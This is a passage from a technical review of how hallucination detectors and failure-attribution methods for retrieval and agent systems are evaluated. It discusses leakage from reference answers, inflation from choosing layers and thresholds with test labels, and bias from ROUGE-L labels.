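The difference of 0.056 is 7 of 126 runs, so the answer accounts for about a fifth of AgenTracer's lead over the rule. On the 58 hand-crafted runs, AgenTracer's accuracy was 0.207 with or without the answer. Some other models did worse with the answer. On the algorithm-generated runs, Llama-3.2-3B found 2.38% of the decisive steps with it and 8.73% without it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer can mislead a model.

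The baseline matters more for the weaker methods. GPT-4o scores 15.31% without the answer, slightly below the rule's 15.9%. Even its best result with the answer, about 25%, isn't clearly better than the rule's, because the interval for the difference includes zero.

Naagarajan and Streif found that the released code always supplies the correct answer, so someone who reuses the benchmark can also get the easier setting without choosing it. When the two researchers ran the code unchanged with Qwen2.5-7B, the whole-log method found 15.1% of the decisive steps, again fewer than the rule found.

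Later methods have done better without the answer than AgenTracer did with it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports 47.6% for SOAP on the algorithm-generated runs. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% and states a lead of 8.7 points over AgenTracer, which is consistent with a comparison against AgenTracer's score without the answer.

However, Who&When contains only failures, so all of these results assume that someone already knows the run failed, which is itself a correctness label. In one experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fed AgenTracer's diagnoses back to three agent systems and improved their results by 4.8% to 14.2%. The tracer didn't see the correct answers, but by their description it received failed runs. A live system would first need some sign that a run had failed, such as a crash or a customer complaint.

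Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, study agents that search several times before answering. In each test, they corrupt the result of one search, let the agent continue from there, and check whether a diagnostic method can identify which search they corrupted. Their four main methods all receive the reference answer. Pothuru and colleagues are unusually open about this dependence and call the methods "oracle-assisted benchmark instruments rather than deployable diagnosers".

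One method measures how much of the correct final answer appears in each search result and attributes the failure to the earliest search whose result contains too little of it. When the fault replaced or spoiled whole documents, this method found 91% of the faults in the first search and none in the second or third. Early results rarely contain the final answer, so the method selected the first search in 96% of failures. Another method repeats one search on a clean copy of the documents and checks whether the answer improves. When the fault was a single altered fact in the second search, this method found 59% of the faults and a language model that read the log found 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the search requires a second kind of ground truth, a corrected copy of the documents, which a company with an error in its documents doesn't have. Pothuru and colleagues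 didn't run these four methods without the correct answer, so their results don't show how much having it helps.

### Removing passages

A company can find out which passages influenced an answer by removing them. The basic version, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's own answer falls:

drop for passage i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

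No part of the formula uses the correct answer or the gold passage. In the Scottish example, the model might give its answer, "Robert the Bruce", these probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Robert the Bruce" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | – |
| Without the Bruce passage | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| Without the Wallace passage | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| Without the third passage | 0.60 | 0 |

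The model took its answer from the Bruce passage. The negative value means that the Wallace passage made this answer slightly less likely, which is a hint that the passages disagree, but we can't tell from it which passage is right.

Leave-one-out fails when two passages state the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other in place and both appear unimportant. *ContextCite* addresses this by removing many random combinations of sources, recording the probability of the response each time, and fitting a linear model that gives each source a weight. The language model has to process the prompt again for every combination. A supporting passage can also appear unimportant if the language model can state the fact without any of the sources.

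In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) extract the names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and match each to the piece of retrieved text closest to it in wording, meaning and any numbers. Their method then removes the best match, or changes details such as punctuation, and checks whether each item is still supported. They use the results to train a model that marks unsupported entities. The model reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-2-13B.

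The removal test is meant to expose accidental matches, but it may also penalize a true fact that only one passage mentions. In the Scottish example, "William Wallace" would lose its support once the test removed the Wallace passage.

### Checking claims against the retrieved text

A text entails a claim if someone who accepts the text would have to accept the claim. *Ragas* (2023) used this idea to define faithfulness without a reference answer, on the grounds that developers usually don't have one. *QuIM-RAG* (2025) gives the formula:

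faithfulness = claims in the model's answer that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the model's answer

Faithfulness has the same form as context recall, but its claims come from the model's answer instead of the reference answer. This makes it usable at deployment, but it also means the metric can't be used to detect what the answer left out.

The check can catch the error that attention did not reveal. If no passage supports the claim that Robert the Bruce became guardian in 1297, faithfulness is 0, however much the model attended to the passages.

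The verdict on each claim comes from a second model. Elchafei and colleagues use a classifier trained on entailment and subtract its probability of contradiction from its probability of entailment, so that negative scores indicate conflict. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask Qwen-2.5-32B whether the source supports a claim and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

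P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The test used 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers that another detector had already flagged. Human annotators had marked text in 1,206 of these claims as hallucinated. The check had a good AUROC of 0.881, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of its alarms were false. One reason is that most claims were sound, so even a modest error rate among them produced many false alarms.

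Software that acts on these alarms can change answers that don't need correcting. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried deleting, replacing or rewriting the flagged claims, and the process edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in their starting set that the annotators considered clean. Deletion can also remove true information. One answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the date, and deleting the claim removed both.

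A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a checker uses the source. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on HaluEval and then removed the source text from the test. F1 fell by 24% on summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering, so the model was judging those answers almost entirely from the question and the answer. The paper suggests this is because false answers contain implausible names and numbers. But HaluEval's false answers are also much longer than its correct ones, and length is at least as likely an explanation.

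### Detecting missing evidence before the model answers

Entailment checks can't run until there is an answer to check. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ask whether software can tell from the question and the passages alone that evidence is missing. One of their example questions is when the director of *Parasite* was born. A passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year are together sufficient to answer it. If a passage about the film's award replaces the one with the birth year, both passages are still relevant, but they no longer contain the answer.

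Models often fail to notice when documents lack the answer to a question. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered from the documents.

The proposed detector, RINSE, combines three scores. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, one checks whether any passage contains an answer, and one comes from a small language model that reads all the passages together. RINSE corrects each score for the number of passages, puts the three on a common scale and adds them. Building the training and test examples requires knowing which passages are sufficient, but scoring a new question does not.

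Chen and colleagues measure how often a method ranks sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence from the same example, where chance is 0.5. Averaged over six datasets, RINSE scored 0.837, compared with 0.746 for Self-RAG, the best earlier method, and 0.784 for a frontier model asked directly. On passages from real search systems, RINSE scored 0.813. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU, which is fast enough to run before every answer.

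Removing evidence to create a test can introduce unintended clues, as ChatGPT's long answers did in HaluEval. On HotpotQA, the replacement passage usually shared fewer important words with the question, and a simple measure of this overlap scored 0.941 without judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on pairs that were tied on this measure. RINSE scored 0.776, still ahead of Self-RAG at 0.665 and the frontier model at 0.709. On another dataset, NeoQA, it scored only 0.644 once both sides had the same number of supporting passages. RINSE seems to recognise missing evidence, but some of its average score may come from how the researchers built the examples.

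### When the retrieved text is wrong or incomplete

Suppose the passage about Bong Joon-ho gives his birth year as 1959 instead of 1969, and the model answers "1959". Removing the passage would sharply reduce the answer's probability, which shows that the model used it. An entailment check would find that the passage fully supports the answer, and a gap detector would find that the passage appears to answer the question. All three substitutes would pass the wrong answer, even though each measurement is accurate.

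Pothuru and colleagues deliberately create this situation by altering a single fact in an otherwise relevant document. They then sort the agent's answers into those that repeat the altered fact, those that are correct anyway, and those that are wrong in some other way. They can do this only because they know the original fact.

Incomplete retrieved text causes a similar problem. If a drug has three serious side effects and the retrieved passages mention two, an answer that lists those two has a faithfulness of 1. Context recall would be 0.67, but calculating it requires the full list. A gap detector may miss the omission because the question doesn't indicate how many side effects there are. Such gaps are probably common when a question needs several facts, since Banerjee and colleagues found that searches return at least one relevant passage far more often than all of them.

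Comparing the model's answers with and without the documents can alert a user to a possible error, but it can't show which answer is correct. Elchafei and colleagues asked about the national descent of a Grand Vizier of the Ottoman Empire, for which the reference answer is "Serb". GPT-4o mini answered "Serb" without documents and "Bosnian" when it could combine the documents with its own knowledge. A user who saw both answers would have known that something was wrong, but not which answer to believe. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "Bosnian" both times, so the comparison would not have alerted the user.

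## Test labels used to choose layers, thresholds and settings

Test labels can raise a detector's published performance even if its score is computed without a reference answer. This can happen when researchers use the labels to choose which layer or attention heads to read, whether a high score counts for or against an answer, or where to set the cut-off. The chosen setting may have done best on those questions by chance, or it may work well only on that dataset.

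### How much luck can add

A useless score has a true AUROC of 0.5, but on a small test set its measured AUROC will usually fall a little above or below that. With n₁ hallucinated and n₀ correct answers, the standard deviation is

SD = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀))

For 100 answers of each kind, the standard deviation is √(201 / 120,000) = 0.041. Suppose a researcher tests 32 independent useless scores, one per layer, and keeps the best. The largest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer averages 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 = 0.585. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the layer contains a weak but real signal.

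The inflation grows with the number of options and shrinks with the size of the test set. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads to choose from.

| Answers in the test set | Standard deviation | Average best of 32 | Average best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hallucinated, 100 correct | 0.041 | 0.585 | 0.633 |
| 1,000 hallucinated, 1,000 correct | 0.013 | 0.527 | 0.542 |
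| 5,000 hallucinated, 5,000 correct | 0.006 | 0.512 | 0.519 |

A researcher who also reverses scores after seeing the labels can turn an AUROC of 0.42 into 0.58. The best of 32 useless layers then averages about 0.60 on the smallest test set, which has 200 answers. Using the labels to choose the cut-off inflates accuracy instead of AUROC. On the same 200 answers, a single useless score averages about 54% accuracy at the best cut-off.

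Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same running vector. If the chance errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 32 would average 0.527 instead of 0.585. Some layers also carry more information about correctness than others, so part of the best layer's lead can be real. The inflation is only the part that would disappear on new questions of the same kind.

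*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC at its "best block", the layer with the highest average over three random seeds. In every comparison, the best probe beat the best detector based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367. Luck in choosing a layer could not produce a lead that large, so choosing layers this way does little to weaken the conclusion that the best probe is better. It would matter much more if two probes were only 0.02 apart.

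### The best layer changes with the subject

A larger test set makes it less likely that a layer scores best by luck, but it doesn't help if different kinds of question need different layers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* compares three scores that need no training. The hidden score measures the volume that a response's activations span, matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The scores come from running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prewritten answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of a historical event, and questions about how often a word occurs in a list.

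The study reports the highest AUROC across all layers, which are numbered 0 to 31. The table gives the results for the largest numerical errors, with the best layer in brackets.

| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 (30) | 0.92 (30) | 0.86 (31) |
| History | 0.69 (16) | 0.56 (16) | 0.75 (16) |
| Counting | 0.53 (14) | 0.53 (30) | 0.65 (16) |
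| All three together | 0.57 (30) | 0.56 (30) | 0.60 (30) |

According to the study's text, the best layers for history and counting are between 14 and 16. The pattern is clear for history, but on counting the best layer for matrix entropy is 30. The AUROC at that layer is 0.53, so nearly all layers must be close to chance, and the choice between them may mean little.

The scores do much worse on the three subjects together because their typical values differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A company whose users ask about many subjects would therefore get results closer to the bottom row than the top one. The study chose the best layer for the bottom row too.

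The right sign also depends on the kind of error. The study included incoherent responses, which repeat a statement several times with conflicting answers. On multiplication and history, the hidden score and the attention score had an AUROC of 0.00 for these responses. That is the highest value over all layers, so every layer ranked incoherent responses as safer than correct ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 1.00, but they would no longer detect wrong numbers. A researcher with labels can choose the sign for each type of error, but a user doesn't know which type to expect.

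To address this, the study compares each response with altered versions of itself. A program adds −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, computes the score for all six variants, and measures how many standard deviations the original lies from their average. For the smallest errors in the combined subjects, this raised the AUROC to 0.96 with the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 with the attention score. The method needs no reference answer, but it does require locating the number in the response. The test may also have been easy, because when an answer is wrong by 1, for instance, one of the six variants is the correct answer. A model's mistakes about history or business will not usually be so close to the truth.

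### A precedent in image localization

Researchers who locate objects in photographs ran into the same problem years earlier. Weakly supervised object localization is meant to avoid paying people to draw boxes around objects. A classifier learns only from image labels such as "duck", and a program then uses the classifier's internal activity to draw a box around the duck. The standard method since 2016 has been class activation mapping (CAM), which scores how strongly each part of the image supports the class. The program keeps the parts that score above a threshold and draws the tightest box around the largest connected region.

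CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Researchers later designed methods to highlight the whole object, and published accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that researchers had used human-drawn boxes to choose settings for their methods. Of the five post-CAM methods examined, three had used test-set results to choose settings, and a fourth had searched over a grid of thresholds. A longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), gives thresholds of 20% of the map's highest value for CAM and 15% for CutMix. The paper on another method, ADL, didn't discuss its threshold, and for two more methods,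 Choe, Oh and colleagues could not tell from the code which threshold had produced the results.

At the same threshold, a method that spreads its scores over more of the image gets a larger box. The larger box can look like progress even if the map is no better at separating the duck from the water. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold, most of the differences between methods disappeared.

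They then tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on every dataset and network. For all methods, they chose between the combinations using the same small set of images with boxes, separate from the test images. The table shows the average over three datasets and three types of network.

| Method | Average score | Difference from CAM |
|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 63.8 | – |
| Hide-and-Seek | 64.0 | +0.2 |
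| CutMix | 63.9 | +0.1 |
| ADL | 63.7 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 62.7 | −1.1 |
| Simple model trained on the tuning boxes | 75.7 | +11.9 |

Three years of reported progress had shrunk to 0.2 points. The boxes were also far more useful for training than for choosing settings. In the last row, a simple model trained directly on five or ten boxed images per class beat every method that used the same boxes only for tuning.

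The comparison still uses the boxes on the test images to find the best threshold for each method. This treats the methods equally, but users without boxes could not find those thresholds. Choe and colleagues also originally evaluated each model at the point in training where it had located objects best on the tuning images. They later withdrew this choice because accuracy fluctuates so much early in training that they came to regard these peaks as noise. They now recommend using the final model.

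Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how well methods locate objects when no bounding boxes are available for choosing the model or threshold. They chose the model by how well it classified images and set the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits a map's values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. The table shows the share of birds that CAM located correctly.

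| Source of the model choice and threshold | Birds located correctly |
|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes on the test images | 70.4% |
| Human-drawn boxes on separate validation images | 69.2% |
| Boxes drawn by a region proposal network | 68.9% |
| Boxes drawn with CLIP | 68.0% |
| Class labels and Otsu's method | 29.4% |
| Boxes drawn by Selective Search | 22.8% |

Choosing settings on the test images instead of separate ones added only 1.2 percentage points to accuracy for CAM and 3.9 for ADL. Choosing them without any boxes lowered CAM's accuracy by 41 points. Most of the published accuracy therefore depended on having boxes for similar images, and only a little on having them for the test images. One reason boxes matter is that a model locates objects best early in training, while its classification keeps improving for much longer, so choosing the best classifier tends to select a model that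 has become worse at locating objects.

Automatically drawn boxes recovered nearly all of the loss when they came from a good source. CLIP needs no boxes because it is trained on pairs of images and texts. The region proposal network had learned from human-drawn boxes on other images. Selective Search, an older method with no training, drew boxes that overlapped poorly with the human-drawn ones and led to a bad threshold. A substitute for labels can therefore be worse than having none, and a developer needs at least a few labelled examples to find out whether it is.

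### ReDeEP's heads and layers

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built ReDeEP to detect hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents. They assume that the documents are correct and relevant, and that hallucinations arise when a model relies too much on what it learned in training. They measure this reliance with two scores for each token the model writes.

The External Context Score measures how far an attention head's reading of the documents shows up in the output. The program finds the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, averages their activations x at the last layer, and compares the result with the activations of the new token t:

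E = cos(average of x over the attended tokens, x of token t)

The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction. The program applies the logit lens before and after the block and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ:

P = JSD(probabilities before the block, probabilities after the block)

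The detector adds up P over a chosen set of layers, subtracts the sum of E over a chosen set of attention heads, and averages the result over the response:

H = α · ΣP − β · ΣE

Every part of H can be computed for a live question, but the choice of heads and layers and the weights α and β depend on labels. Sun and colleagues used labelled validation data, not the test set, to look for heads and layers whose scores correlate with the hallucination labels and to tune the settings separately for each model and dataset. Someone with a new collection of documents has no such labels and has to borrow the settings from elsewhere.

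In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran ReDeEP on Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on the dataset being tested and with settings tuned on a different dataset.

| Tested on | Settings from RAGTruth | Settings from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

With RAGTruth's settings, ReDeEP was no better than guessing on Dolly. Recall alone would not show this. It was 0.868 with either set of settings, because a cut-off of about 0.15 flagged most responses whether or not they were hallucinated.

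Dolly's settings reduced performance much less on RAGTruth, perhaps because many different heads and layers can detect the type of task, which helps predict hallucination in that dataset. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summarisation and writing text from structured data, and models hallucinate much more often on the structured-data task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every response to that task and no others. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.712, against 0.733 for ReDeEP and 0.746 for a ReDeEP variant that compares longer chunks of text.

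| RAGTruth task | Share of test responses hallucinated | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from data | 82% | 0.395 |
| Answering questions | 35% | 0.636 |
| Summarising news | 34% | 0.577 |
| All three together | 50% | 0.732 |

If the tasks are equally large, the rule flags 54% of all hallucinated responses and 12% of the correct ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two shares, or 0.71. The same effect explains how ReDeEP can do better on the whole dataset than on any part. Many of the pairs in the overall AUROC consist of a hallucinated text written from data and a correct answer or summary, and a score that is higher for the data task ranks those pairs correctly. Within the data task, ReDeEP ranked responses worse than chance.

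One RAGTruth task is easy to identify from the activations because its prompts contain JSON data. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. Tuning on all of RAGTruth would favor heads and layers that respond to JSON, and the resulting settings would be useless for documents in other formats.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a simple linear probe, which reached 0.795 on the whole dataset. They describe this result, from layer 15, as the best, so part of the probe's lead over ReDeEP may come from choosing among layers. They recommend tuning every detector on one dataset and testing it on another, including detectors such as ReDeEP whose scores need no training.

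In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) try to avoid choosing heads and layers. To measure reliance on the documents, they replace them with random ones and check how much the next-token probabilities change. To measure reliance on the model's own knowledge, they combine all the layers and give a higher score when the final prediction emerges late. A single weight, λ, balances the two measures. The method had an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG, another dataset of answers from documents, with all four models they tested.

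LUMINA has fewer settings, but its RAGTruth score can still benefit from differences between tasks. Yeh and colleagues validate their measure of internal knowledge by showing that it is higher when a model writes from data than when it summarises. The data task also has by far the most hallucinations, so that difference alone would raise the AUROC on the combined dataset. Separate results for each task would show how well LUMINA detects hallucinations without this advantage.

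### Choosing a layer without correctness labels

Wang and colleagues' method, FEPoID ("first effective peak of intrinsic dimension"), picks the layer from the shape of the activations, without using information about which answers are correct. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points really varies. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of one.

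1. At each layer, record the activations at one token for every answer in the training and validation sets. Each answer becomes a point with thousands of coordinates.
2. For each point, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour.
3. Estimate the dimension d from these ratios. In theory, half of them exceed 2^(1/d), so the middle ratio is 2 for one dimension and about 1.07 for ten.
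4. List the layers where d is higher than at the layers on either side, and go through these peaks from the earliest to the latest.
5. Reject a peak if d climbs without a break over the layers that follow and ends up higher than the peak. The method looks seven layers ahead in models with 8 billion parameters.
6. Use the earliest peak that survives, or the earliest of all if none does.

The dimension often has one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects the meaning of the text, which is useful for judging an answer, while the late peak reflects the exact words the model is about to write. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would often select the late peak.

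The table compares FEPoID with that simpler rule and with a rule that uses labels, which trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest error on labelled validation questions. The figures are average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, measured at the last token of the response.

| Choice of layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
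|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation error | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

FEPoID clearly beats the highest dimension in most cases, but on questions it is hardly better than using validation labels. The two also performed almost equally when Wang and colleagues read the end of the first sentence instead, with validation labels slightly better on the smallest, 1-billion-parameter model. FEPoID's advantage is larger on summaries. It is also faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers compared with 30.

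The probe at the chosen layer still has to learn from labelled answers, but the method removes the chance to pick that layer by its test result. The method still requires choosing how many layers to look ahead. Wang and colleagues look only three layers ahead in the smallest model. Changing this number barely affects the results in most of their tests, but on TriviaQA a longer look-ahead helped when they read the end of the first sentence.

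### Choosing layers with training labels

Anyone who trains a probe already has labelled answers and can also use them to choose the layer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, do this with a procedure called LayerMix. It splits the training data into five parts, then trains a logistic probe at each layer on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this so that each part is used once for testing. It keeps the five layers with the highest average AUROC, retrains their probes on all the training data, and averages the five predictions for each new answer. The procedure takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

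| Layers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen afterwards | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

These results are averages over three models and three datasets. LayerMix slightly outperforms the best single layer without using the test labels, so there seems to be little reason to choose a layer by its test result. The middle layer, which requires no choice, comes within 0.013 of LayerMix.

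Lee and colleagues also measured the inflation from selection, which is rarely done. They repeated the experiment under a stricter procedure, with one round of data splitting inside another, and found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010. This is most of the gap between LayerMix and the middle layer, although it is small next to an AUROC of 0.95 and they call it negligible.

All of these AUROCs come from prewritten answers. Lee and colleagues applied a direction learned from such answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe trained and tested on the prewritten answers. Cross-validation keeps the test labels from influencing the choice of layer, but it can't detect differences between the whole dataset and live use, because the training and test parts share the same peculiarities.

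*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) therefore describes a stricter rule, which chooses the layer from other datasets entirely. To prepare a detector for one of six question-answering datasets, it splits each of the other five into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation. At every layer, it fits a simple probe from the difference between the average activations of truthful and false answers, and then selects

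layer = the j with the highest average AUROC at layer j over the five validation sets

The layer then stays fixed for every later experiment on the sixth dataset. A company that opens its service to a new subject is in the same position, because it has labels for the old subjects but none for the new one. If the new subject needs a very different layer, as multiplication did compared with history, this rule will choose a poor one, but the published AUROC will show the drop in performance before any user relies on the method.

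## Reference answers used to grade detectors

Grading a detector with reference answers is legitimate because the labels are used only after the detector has produced its scores. But the labels can be wrong, which can make the published AUROC wrong too.

### Errors that the labels and the detector share

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, examine how mistakes by the program that labels the answers affect the AUROC. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC towards chance:

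measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labeled "hallucinated" that are actually correct, and b is the share of answers labeled "correct" that are actually hallucinated. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.71. The label errors shrink every detector's margin over chance by the same proportion, so the better detector should still score higher.

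Labelling mistakes are more harmful when they follow the same pattern as the detector's scores. Suppose a test set has four correct answers, two short and two long, and two hallucinated answers, one short and one long. A detector that gives long answers a higher hallucination score has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. If the labelling program wrongly marks the two long correct answers as hallucinated, three of the four answers labelled hallucinated are long and both answers labelled correct are short. The AUROC rises to 0.875, although the detector still does no better than chance on the true labels.

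Santilli and colleagues prove that any property of the answers can distort the AUROC in this way if it influences both the labels and the detector. Their main example is length, which many detectors depend on, sometimes indirectly. One common score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the product gets smaller with every token, so longer answers look less certain.

### How ROUGE-L penalises long answers

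Many labelling programs use ROUGE-L, a measure that Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If this sequence has L words, the reference has m and the model's answer has n, then

recall = L / m

precision = L / n

ROUGE-L = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 2L / (m + n)

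This version gives recall and precision equal weight. Researchers typically count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5, though some use 0.3. The table shows the rule applied to the Scottish question, whose reference answer is "William Wallace".

| Model's answer | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "William Wallace" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Correct |
| "The Scottish hero who became guardian of Scotland in 1297 was William Wallace." | 13 | 2 | 0.27 | Hallucinated |
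| "William Shakespeare" | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | Correct |

The full-sentence answer fails even though it is correct, and the wrong name passes. With a two-word reference, an answer longer than six words cannot reach a score of 0.5, and one longer than 11 words cannot reach 0.3.

Lin developed the measure for summarisation contests that counted only recall. Recall is 1 for the full sentence, however long it is. But Santilli and colleagues point out that a model could also get a recall of 1 by listing several wrong names along with the right one.

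### Replacing ROUGE with a language model

A language model can instead read the question, the reference and the answer, and decide whether the answer is correct. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this changes published results. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets and ran six detectors on the answers. They graded the same detector scores against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o mini.

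To validate the judge, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but about 60% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as hallucinations were correct, compared with 26% for the judge. These error rates aren't typical, because the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. An appendix suggests that the sample contained only disagreements, but then the two could not both have caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. ROUGE was also stricter on the full dataset. When the prompt contained no example answers, it marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct.

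The next table gives the AUROCs on NQ-Open without examples. Perplexity is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Length-normalized entropy averages uncertainty per token over ten sampled answers, and semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are different measures of how widely the model's activations spread. The detector in the last row is the number of tokens in the answer.

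| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

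With ROUGE labels, answer length beats all six detectors on both models, and eRank comes second. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best on both models. Whether a researcher would choose eRank or semantic entropy therefore depends on the labels.

The study's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers, where the score fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divide the fall by the new score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.

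They conclude that scores drop steeply for all methods under the judge, but their results are more mixed. For Llama, length-normalized entropy rises from 0.521 to 0.605 on NQ-Open, and semantic entropy rises from 0.769 to 0.832 on the trivia questions. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity and semantic entropy hardly change for Llama, while Eigenscore falls from 0.763 to 0.686.

Length probably explains much of the inflation. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. But perplexity's correlation was 0.84 for Llama, and its AUROC barely moved, so length can't be the whole explanation. Some of the inflation may also come from the researchers reversing scores after seeing the labels. No AUROC is below 0.5, even for nearly useless scores, which suggests that they did this.

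Two further experiments suggest that length plays a role. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts, the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. When they put five short example answers in the prompt, eRank's average loss for Llama shrank from 0.127 to 0.029, presumably because the model's answers became more like the references. eRank's loss for Mistral remained large, at 0.133.

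Length also helps somewhat to predict which answers are wrong, because wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.784 and 0.732 for the best detector. A detector that can't beat answer length is therefore of little use, whichever labels researchers choose.

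Santilli and colleagues reached similar conclusions with eight detectors, four models and four datasets. Answer length did about as well as the detectors when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when the labels came from a language model. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the labels from language models agreed best with the human labels.

### Faithful to the reference or factually correct

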